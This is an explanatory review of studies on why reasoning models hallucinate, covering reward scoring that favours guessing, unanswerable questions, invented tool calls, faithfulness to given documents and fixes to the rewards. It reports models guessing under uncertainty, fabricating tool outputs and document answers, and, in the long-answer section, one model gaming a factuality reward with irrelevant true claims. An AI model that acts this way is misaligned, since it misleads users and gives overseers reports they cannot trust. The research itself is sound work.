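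Even with a fairly good signal of which answers are right, a model that withholds doubtful answers will also withhold many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it decide which answers to withhold. Similarly, in the birthday table, a model with exact dates for 12% of people could make no errors by answering only for them, if it could tell which people they were, but a model whose guess for every person has a 20% chance of being right has no such group to pick out.

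Published scores for separating right from wrong factual answers mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a score of 0.71 that got 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At a score of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%, and the share fell below 5% only at scores of 0.95 or more. They suggest that models should state their uncertainty instead of either answering confidently or not answering. Users would then still get the right answers, with a warning about doubtful ones.

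None of these signals directly identifies compute-limited questions, because a low score before answering could mean either that the model lacks the fact or that it needs to reason to recall it. Calderon and colleagues describe the choice of when to reason as an unsolved problem of self-knowledge.

Users have even less information, because they cannot see the training data or the model's internal state. The subject's popularity offers some guidance. Llama 3 8B answered 5% of questions correctly when the subject's Wikipedia page had few visitors and 52% when it had many. Popularity is a weaker guide for the largest models, which have also stored most facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages. Users can also consider whether the answer could be inferred from other facts. If they want an exact date or serial number that can't be inferred, and the model declines to answer at low reasoning effort,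 a confident answer at high effort may be a recovered memory or a guess, and users cannot tell which from the answer alone.

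## How training for reasoning changes willingness to guess

Whether a model guesses when it lacks a fact depends partly on how its developer scored its answers during training. Developers usually reward reasoning models only for right answers, so "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. Several studies find that models trained this way abstain less often. The effect on factual accuracy is less consistent, and depends on the training method and on what each study counts as a hallucination.

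### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, and guessing can never lower the score, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues compare this with students who bluff in an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

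Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty based on a confidence threshold, *t*. A wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points and an abstention still scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the average score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering gains an average of 0.2 points at 80% confidence (0.8 − 0.2 × 3) and loses an average of 0.2 points at 70% confidence (0.7 − 0.3 × 3). A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience's right-minus-wrong score, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

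Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a heavy penalty favors models that abstain more, and a light one favors models that guess more. If the threshold is stated, a model can adjust how often it answers, so the same model could do best at every threshold. This only works if the model can estimate its chance of being right, which current models do imperfectly.

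The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning that compares each response with the average of its group, as DeepSeek-R1's training did. Suppose a model responds to a question 16 times, with 2 right answers, 6 wrong answers and 8 abstentions. If right answers score 1 and all other responses score 0, the average is 0.125. Wrong answers and abstentions both score below average, so training discourages them equally. If wrong answers score −3 instead, the average drops to −1. Abstentions still score 0, which is now above average, so training encourages them.

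This argument shows what the scoring rewards, but not how strongly real models respond to it. That requires comparing models before and after training.

### Training recipes and factual accuracy

Yao and colleagues compared reasoning models with the models they were built from, or the closest available equivalents, on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They grouped the reasoning models by training method. The full method, used for DeepSeek-R1, is supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought followed by reinforcement learning. Some developers use only reinforcement learning, and others use only distillation, in which a model imitates the reasoning traces of a stronger model. The table gives accuracy before and after training for seven of the twelve pairs.

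| Recipe | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
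| Reinforcement learning alone | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation alone | Llama 3.1 8B → R1 distilled version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Distillation alone | Llama 3.3 70B → R1 distilled version | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models trained with the full training recipe improved on both tests. Reinforcement learning alone lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons. In Yao and colleagues' averages of the two tests, all five distilled models lost accuracy, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

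The recipe may not have caused these differences. Companies tend to use the full recipe for their flagship models, which also receive other kinds of training. One of the four successes, Qwen3-32B, comes from comparing the same model with reasoning on and off, so it doesn't measure the effect of training. Repetitive reasoning and answers that contradict the chain of thought explain only part of the losses, since most wrong outputs showed neither fault.

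Yao and colleagues also found that the models trained by reinforcement learning alone or distillation alone were less well calibrated, and that a classifier could extract less information about uncertainty from their internal states. Such models may therefore have less information about when to abstain.

These accuracy figures do not show whether a model guesses more, because they count wrong answers and abstentions together. R1 could be more accurate than V3 and still give more wrong answers if it abstained less often.

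### Why studies of the same models disagree

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reach the opposite conclusion about R1. On TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA and the Chinese-language HalluQA, they found more hallucination after reasoning training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, also found that R1 did worse than V3 on six sets of questions that call for long answers. They split each answer into claims and checked each claim with web searches.

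| Test | What the score counts | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Right answers | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA | Right answers | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HalluQA | Truthful answers | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| HaluEval-QA | Correct choices between two answers | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| Six long-answer tests | Claims supported by web search | 55.0% | 44.7% |

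These results can all be correct. SimpleQA and TriviaQA measure how many facts a model can recall, and they score an abstention the same as a wrong answer. TruthfulQA and HalluQA measure how often a model avoids saying something false, so an abstention doesn't lower the score. A model that becomes more willing to guess can therefore do better on the recall tests and worse on the truthfulness tests. In long answers, a model can also recall the main fact correctly but add false details. R1's long answers contained fewer supported claims than V3's (an average of 27.0 against 30.7), so its lower precision did not come with more supported detail. The reasoning model QwQ-32B produced more supported claims than Qwen2.5-32B (27.3 against 21.9), but a smaller share of its claims were supported (38.3% against 51.4%).

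Greater willingness to guess cannot explain R1's decline on HaluEval-QA, where the model only has to choose between two answers. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. The sample included no questions on which reasoning had corrected an error, so it cannot show how often reasoning helped.

Some other scores on this test are hard to interpret. A small Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 11.6%, although choosing at random would score about 50%. This suggests that many of its responses contained no usable choice. If so, the test partly measured whether the model could finish the task in the required form. Li and Ng's results also include an exception to their conclusion. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, with 62.4% against 59.0% on TruthfulQA, although the two models differ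 in more than their reasoning.

Li and Ng give three theoretical reasons why right-or-wrong rewards might cause hallucinations:

- Training is unstable when right answers are rare. Most attempts then produce no learning signal, and a few produce a large one. If a model is right 1% of the time, the standard deviation of the signal is about ten times its average.
- The model has to keep trying varied answers in order to find the right one, and this randomness can produce false statements.
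- A model that always gives the same wrong answer always earns zero, so training gives it no reason to change.

These points better explain why such training may fail to remove errors than why it would add them. For example, a model that gets stuck on a wrong answer must already have tended to give that answer.

### Questions that have no answer

Unanswerable questions measure willingness to guess more directly, because any definite answer to them is unjustified. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition mathematics problems so that they no longer had a definite answer. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. The altered version omits the condition that the numbers start with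 1, so many answers are possible. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. It invented the missing condition, much as models answering from memory invent a supporting fact.

Researchers trained four small models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 ordinary mathematics problems and instructed them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. After training, all four models abstained less often on unanswerable questions. On one set of unanswerable school problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%.

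They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the model a point for abstaining on those. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention on unanswerable school problems | 8% | 85% |
| Abstention on unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy on answerable school problems (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% |
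| Accuracy on answerable competition problems (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% |

This is strong evidence that the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused much of the drop in abstention. The amount of unanswerable material needed to restore abstention varied. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely changed with 10% unanswerable material but abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions with 30%. With 50% unanswerable material, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

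The factual questions behind the 99% figure, such as "where are all aliens located?", have no answer, so a model that abstained on every factual question would score 100%. Song and colleagues tested accuracy only on mathematics, so their results do not show whether the model still answered factual questions it could get right.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones from 20 datasets. Some have false premises or no known answer, and others leave out essential information. For example, a dog owner says the dose is 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they came from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in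 mathematics and science, where the same training improved accuracy on answerable questions.

Both of these reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning traces. Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training, provides better evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning. Its abstention improved on most kinds of question during supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The copies share the same size and pretraining, so neither can explain the fall.

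Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long the models could reason. When the reasoning model s1.1 had up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. The distilled Llama model showed the same trend, but results for o1 were mixed. In many cases the models expressed doubt in their chain of thought but not in their final answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, without making them decline many more answerable questions.

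The final answer may therefore not show doubt from earlier in the process. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems even when the models do not abstain. However, most of these questions contain a flaw that a careful reader could find, such as a missing value for a dog's weight. Noticing such a flaw is a different skill from recognising that one has forgotten a fact, such as the date of an award.

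### Calls to tools that do not exist

Many models can call tools, such as a calculator or a weather service, by writing a request that other software carries out. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would admit that they lacked the tool they needed. The model had no tools in one test and only an irrelevant tool in the other, with 296 requests in each. A model asked for the current time in Park Forest Village, for example, might invent a clock function and its output.

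The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. As the model improved at mathematics, its tool hallucinations became more frequent on both tests. The increase cannot have come from a habit of calling tools learned in this training, but it may have come from a more general habit of always producing an answer.

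A second experiment trained the same model to use tools, with and without a chain of thought before each call.

| Model | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without a chain of thought | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with a chain of thought | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

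Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely linked to reasoning, rather than to reinforcement learning in general. The comparison supports this conclusion but doesn't settle it, because the model trained with a chain of thought also learned the task much better. It may have hallucinated more because it had learned more thoroughly that calling a tool earns a reward. A general decline in ability is unlikely to explain the increase, since the model still followed ordinary instructions almost as well as before.

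Switching reasoning on in a finished model had a smaller and less consistent effect. With no tools available, Qwen3-8B hallucinated in 4.1% of cases without reasoning and 5.4% with it, a difference of about four requests. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, which is too large to dismiss as chance. However, reasoning models in that test were prompted to think and then call functions, which may have encouraged them to make a call.

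Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that hallucinated in 90.2% of cases with no tools. Telling it not to use any tool it had not been given lowered the rate only to 87.5%. Training it on pairs of responses to prefer an honest refusal to an invented tool call lowered the rate to 55.8%. This training also lowered its score on the original task from 0.45 to 0.34, even though the pairs included cases where using the tool was correct.

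### Rewarding true statements within the reasoning

A reward based only on the final answer does not penalize false statements in the chain of thought, so Li and Ng added a reward for each sentence of reasoning. A checking program compares each sentence with passages from Wikipedia and scores it 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is right. For example, if a response has a right answer and four sentences of reasoning, and the passages support two sentences, contradict one and do neither for the other, it would earn 1 + (1 + 1 − 1 + 0) / 4 = 1.25.

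Li and Ng's method also changes how training treats individual sentences. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages every token of a response that scores above its group's average. Their method discourages false sentences even in high-scoring responses and encourages true ones even in low-scoring responses.

The researchers trained small models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. The model also did better than a version trained on the same data with a reward for the final answer alone. The method needs a reliable passage of evidence for every factual training question. Increasing the number of these questions from 2,000 to 8,000 lowered mathematics scores and reduced the gain on HaluEval-QA. The answer reward still scores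 both an abstention and a wrong answer as 0, so any greater caution must come from the sentence scores.

### Rewarding accurate long answers

A long answer has no single reference answer to check against. Chen and colleagues therefore rewarded the share of its claims that web searches supported, and found that this reward alone was easy to exploit. One model, asked who Leon Wildes was, replied that he was an immigration lawyer and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their full reward for an answer has three parts:

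*F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μW*

Here *T* is the number of claims, *F* is the number of supported claims, and *W* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much detail and relevance count. Adding 1 to *T* penalizes very short answers. A single supported claim scores 0.5 on the first term, while 40 supported claims out of 50 score 0.78.

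The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B trained with different versions of the reward. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
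| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The version with the most accurate claims gave the least useful answers, because it added true statements that had little to do with the question. Chen and colleagues trained their main model for both accuracy and relevance. It made about half as many unsupported claims per answer as the original model (10.8 compared with 22.1), but nearly a third of its claims still lacked support.

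Checking the answers takes a lot of computing power. The standard software took about two minutes per answer, and the researchers cut this to under five seconds by running many checks at once on 32 high-end GPUs, in addition to the 40 they used for training. They evaluated the final model with the original version of the same checking method, without human verification, so some of the improvement may reflect what that method accepts rather than greater accuracy.

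### Comparing reasoning with direct answers during training

Reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared Qwen3-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions with reasoning on and off. Reasoning corrected a wrong answer on 11.7% of the questions and turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 7.5%. Some changes in both directions would occur between any two runs. In one example, a Qwen3 model was asked which country administers Christmas Island. It correctly answered Australia without reasoning, but with reasoning it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

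Their training method, MARGO, has the model answer each question six times with reasoning and twice without. It compares all eight responses with their average score, so the direct answers help set the standard for the reasoned ones. A right answer scores 1 and any other response scores −1, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. Suppose two of the six reasoned answers and both direct answers are right. The reasoned answers alone would average −0.33, and a wrong one would fall 0.67 below that. With the direct answers included, the average is 0, and a wrong reasoned answer falls 1 below it. Training therefore discourages bad reasoning more strongly on questions that the model can answer directly.

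| Average accuracy on six factual tests, with reasoning | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| MARGO | 25.5% | 29.6% |

Mathematics scores rose slightly, so the method did not improve one ability at the expense of the other. But it depends on choosing training questions where reasoning clearly helps or clearly hurts. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen3-4B hardly improved. One result for Qwen3-8B also looks odd. The model got 44 more questions right on the 1,000-question SimpleQA-Verified, a gain of 4.4 points, but only about 34 more right on the whole of SimpleQA, from which those questions come. The gain on the smaller set may therefore partly reflect chance or differences in wording.

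MARGO leaves the incentive to guess in place because it scores an abstention −1, the same as a wrong answer. Even a guess that is very unlikely to be right is therefore worth making. The published results report only accuracy, so they do not show whether the trained models guess more often.

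## Whether reasoning models stay faithful to a document they are given

A model that is given a document can check its reasoning against the text, which it cannot do when it answers from memory. The evidence only partly supports the common assumption that reasoning models therefore hallucinate less on such tasks. Reasoning usually helps a model find and combine information in the document, but it does not reliably help the model notice when information is missing, and it makes many of the tested models more likely to answer anyway.

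### How a document can constrain reasoning

Suppose a tenant gives a model a lease and asks when it ends. The lease starts on 1 March 2024 and runs for 18 months, but states no end date. The model can copy out the start date and the term, calculate that the lease ends on 31 August 2025, and check what it copied against the original clauses. The tenant can check the same two clauses. The lease is in the prompt, unlike the CV that gpt-oss-20b referred to when it reasoned about John Mylopoulos's award.

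Suppose the lease omits the term. A model that looks for it will find nothing and can tell the tenant that the lease does not settle the question. But the way a model produces text does not force it to look for the term, or to stop when it finds nothing. It might write that such leases usually run for a year and correctly calculate an end date from that, but it would have invented the date.

A test of question answering therefore needs some documents that contain the answer and some that don't. Summarisation tests instead measure whether a model adds or distorts anything when it hasn't been asked for information the document lacks.

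### Summaries

The best-known evidence against reasoning models comes from Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection software. Its public leaderboard originally used 1,000 articles, which each model summarised. Vectara's own detector then checked each summary for anything the article did not support. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* compares four reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same developers.

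| Developer | Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 3.9% | R1: 14.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-32B: 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview: 16.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 1.5% | o1: 2.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 1.8% |

The reasoning model did worse in every pair, but only the first two gaps are large. The gap for Google is about five summaries and could be due to chance.

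Vectara then tested whether R1's reasoning was the cause. It put R1's chain of thought for each article into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it when writing the summary. V3's hallucination rate was 3.3%, about the same as before. When Vectara instead told V3 "Let's think step-by-step", the rate fell to 1.5%. These results suggest that reasoning itself was not the cause, since neither R1's reasoning nor V3's own made V3 less faithful. The cause could still be the training that turned V3's base model into R1, which V3 had not gone through.

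To see what R1 was adding, Vectara picked 50 articles at random from those where its detector had flagged only one of the two models' summaries. Five annotators found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. They classed 33 of R1's 46 as benign, meaning world knowledge or common sense supported the addition and a reader would accept it. For example, R1 described *Weekly Idol* as a "South Korean" television show, which is true but was not in the article. In another summary, R1 wrote "cannabis" where the article mentioned only plants in a "grow house".

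Seven of V3's 19 hallucinated summaries were benign. Excluding benign cases, R1 had 13 summaries with more serious hallucinations and V3 had 12. The sample is not representative, however, because it includes only articles on which the detector separated the two models. Vectara acknowledges that this may have inflated R1's share of benign cases.

The detector also seems to have missed more of V3's hallucinations than R1's. Its labels matched the annotators' on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. Since it had flagged exactly one summary in each pair, it must have missed 12 to 15 of V3's hallucinated summaries and 3 to 6 of R1's. The true gap between the models may therefore be smaller than the gap on the leaderboard.

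With a different grader, the gap could have almost disappeared. When Vectara asked a language model whether each summary contained hallucinations, the model agreed with the annotators on only 14% of R1's summaries, mostly because it missed the benign additions. Telling it to check one sentence at a time raised agreement to 78%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Vectara grader that improves a language model's judgements by giving it human-annotated examples.

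In late 2025, Vectara introduced a harder test with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara instructs the models to summarize each article using only its text, without inferences or outside knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4, gpt-oss-120b and R1 all exceeded 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Strong reasoning models can therefore be poor at summarizing faithfully, but these models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that reasoning is the cause.

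*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) also found that reasoning models wrote the most faithful summaries on automatic measures, especially for long documents. It compared o1, o3 and GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 on 100 documents from each of eight collections, including news, dialogue, novels and scientific papers. GPT-4.1 used either a plain prompt or one of eight strategies, such as planning, revising or thinking step by step. Human raters judged GPT-5 the most faithful of the five systems they assessed, but also the least concise. The reasoning models tended to reuse the source's wording, which leaves less room for unsupported additions.

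The step-by-step prompt that helped V3 did not give GPT-4.1 a similar advantage. GPT-4.1 was more faithful than average with the plain prompt, but most of the added strategies gave it low to middling scores.

More reasoning also did not make the reasoning models more faithful. When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, its faithfulness scores fell on all three collections they tested, and its summaries became no more similar to the reference summaries. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were mixed. On scientific papers, one faithfulness measure rose from 0.88 without reasoning to 0.98 with a budget of 256 tokens, then fell to 0.75 with 1,024 tokens. A second measure was highest at 1,024 tokens. This is weak evidence of any effect on Gemini, because the test used only 100 papers and the two measures disagree.

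### Questions with and without an answer in the document

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of reasoning on documents. Its benchmark, PFaithBench, has 3,344 questions, each with two versions of a document. One version contains the answer. In the other, the researchers removed, blurred or replaced the key information and left the rest largely unchanged. They instructed models to use only the document and to say "I don't know" if it lacked the information. A faithful model should answer correctly with the first version and abstain with the second.

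The researchers tested 12 Qwen models with reasoning on and off. The table gives results for six of them.

| Model | Answered when the answer was missing, off → on | Abstained when the answer was present, off → on | Answered correctly when the answer was present, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% → 85% | 11% → 1% | 53% → 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% → 41% | 27% → 6% | 64% → 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% → 56% | 8% → 4% | 78% → 80% |
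| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% → 17% | 6% → 9% | 80% → 78% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30% → 54% | 6% → 3% | 79% → 78% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28% → 57% | 6% → 2% | 79% → 81% |

Reasoning increased unsupported answers in 10 of the 12 models. Qwen3-8B gained many right answers, mostly because it stopped abstaining when the document contained the answer. The larger models had little to gain because they already answered most of those questions. Reasoning raised Qwen3.6-27B's rate of correct answers by 3 percentage points when the document contained the answer, and its rate of unsupported answers by 29 points when the document didn't. The share of questions that Qwen3.6-27B handled correctly both with and without the answer in the document fell from 55% to 34%.

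Qwen3.5-9B is a clear exception. Reasoning nearly halved its unsupported answers, and it handled both versions correctly on 64% of the questions, up from 53%. The 4B and 27B models in the same family both got much worse with reasoning, so size does not explain the difference. Reasoning barely changed how often Qwen3.5-2B gave unsupported answers.

The increase was large on questions that require several facts. Qwen3.6-27B answered 41% of these without reasoning and 79% with it, although the researchers had replaced one of the necessary facts. Some of these answers may have been legitimate. Many of the questions come from HotpotQA, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) cites a finding that one step of reasoning is enough to answer nearly 61% of that set's multi-step questions. The altered document may still contain enough to answer such questions.

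Shortcuts cannot explain the whole increase. Qwen3.6-27B's unsupported answers still rose from 26% to 54% on single-fact questions, where two postgraduate students had checked by hand that the altered document no longer contained enough information to answer.

All 12 models come from one developer, so the result may not hold for other developers' models. The prompt also asked for an explanation with every answer, so the models probably did some reasoning in both modes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that right-or-wrong rewards are partly responsible. That would fit the drop in abstention that Song and colleagues found, but the benchmark does not test the cause.

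### Very long documents

In PFaithBench, a model may know the missing answer from training. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented facts. Software fills a database with fictional people, companies and contracts, then uses templates to turn the records into documents. Some questions are about people or companies that appear nowhere in the documents, and others are about details that a particular document omits. Any specific answer to the first kind must be a fabrication. The study covered 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and processed 172 billion tokens.

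| Length of documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.2% | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.2% | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.3% | 0 |

These are best-case figures because, for each model, Roig used the randomness setting that gave the lowest rate. The typical model fabricated answers to about a quarter of these questions even at the shortest length.

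The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of length, because GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate at the first two lengths, was not among the 11 models in the longest test. Qwen3 Next 80B was tested at all three lengths, and its rate rose from 7.0% to 8.0% and then 10.3%. Other models deteriorated far more. GLM 4.6 also started at 7.0% but reached 13.8% at 128,000 tokens and 69.5% at 200,000.

Models that were good at finding answers in a document could still invent them when the document had none. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of questions correctly when a single document contained the answer. On questions without an answer, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated one 3% of the time and Llama 50%. Roig concludes that resistance to fabrication depends more on training than on size, and the large differences between model families support this. He does not compare models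 with reasoning on and off, so his results cannot show whether reasoning helps with long documents.

### Simulated worlds and computer logs

*HalluWorld* also asks questions that models cannot answer from their training, and it does compare reasoning modes. Its questions cover the grid world, chess positions, and logs of software engineering sessions of up to 60,000 characters. The table compares hallucination rates without reasoning and with medium reasoning effort.

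| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, hardest tests | 19.5% → 17.8% | 20.0% → 17.9% | not reported |
| Grid world, all tests | 5.9% → 6.4% | 7.2% → 7.7% | 4.8% → 5.0% |
| Chess | 33.3% → 24.7% | 39.7% → 19.8% | 48.3% → 0.3% |
| Computer logs | not reported | 20.8% → 17.8% | 13.6% → 5.9% |

With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate rose slightly across the full set of tests, although the hardest grid tests alone would suggest that reasoning makes it more faithful. It misread the scene less often (1.7% against 3.7% without reasoning) but made more mistakes about cause and effect (25.2% against 20.1%).

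Reasoning greatly improves GPT-5.5's chess results, but most people would call these mistakes reasoning errors. A typical question is whether a piece has a defender or what would happen after a given move. The answer follows from the position, so a model that works through the possibilities is more likely to find it. Models without reasoning were also limited to 256 tokens per answer, which may have lowered their scores further.

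The computer logs are the closest to ordinary documents. On questions about details stated in the log, reasoning at medium effort cut GPT-5.5's error rate from 18% to 1%. Reasoning did little for GPT-5.5 on questions where it should recognise that the log does not settle the matter. Its error rate on these was 19% without reasoning and between 16% and 23% with it, depending on effort. There were only about 100 of these questions, so the differences may be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on them fell modestly with reasoning, from 41% to between 36% and 39%.

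### Unfaithful steps in small reasoning models

Small reasoning models are less faithful to a document they are given than larger ones. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with passages that contained the answers. A language model judged 86% of answers from a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 to be faithful, but only 66% of those from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. For Qwen3, the figures were 90% at 1.7 billion parameters and 81% at 0.6 billion. These comparisons don't show whether non-reasoning models of the same size would do better.

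The reasoning traces were much less faithful than the answers. On questions about news articles, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave faithful answers 67% of the time, but only 6% of its traces were free of unsupported sentences. This standard is strict, because one unsupported sentence disqualifies a whole trace. When Nie and colleagues considered only the steps most relevant to the answer, 39% of the traces passed. A model can therefore misread a document and still give an answer that the document supports.

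To find out whether such misreadings matter, the researchers took correct answers with unfaithful reasoning and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the misread details. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 49%. Both figures overstate the usual risk, since the researchers generated five questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors. Still, many of the misreadings were more than careless wording, because the models repeated them when questioned.

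### Training for faithfulness

Nie and colleagues tried to correct this by training on individual steps. A detector from Vectara checks each sentence of the reasoning against the passage. The software keeps everything before the first unsupported sentence and has the model write a new continuation. Training then compares the two versions. If the original gets a reward of −1 and the new version gets 1, their shared beginning gets the average, 0, while training discourages the old continuation and encourages the new one. When the final answer is right, each sentence of the reasoning also gets a reward of 1 if the passage supports it and −1 if not.

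| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Faithful answers | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| Li and Ng's sentence-based rewards | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| Nie and colleagues' method | 79.8% | 62.3 |

The accuracy score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning made answers more faithful but less accurate, and Nie and colleagues report that it made the chains of thought less faithful. Their method improved both the faithfulness and accuracy of answers. A language model judged the final answers, so the gain does not simply come from training the model to score well on the detector.

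This method assumes that the passage contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained models to recognise when it does not. When the document contained the answer, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. When the answer was missing, an abstention earned 1 and any answer −1. After training on pairs of documents like those in the benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B both answered correctly when the document contained the answer and abstained when it did not on 75% of single-fact questions, up from 40%. Its scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics did not fall.

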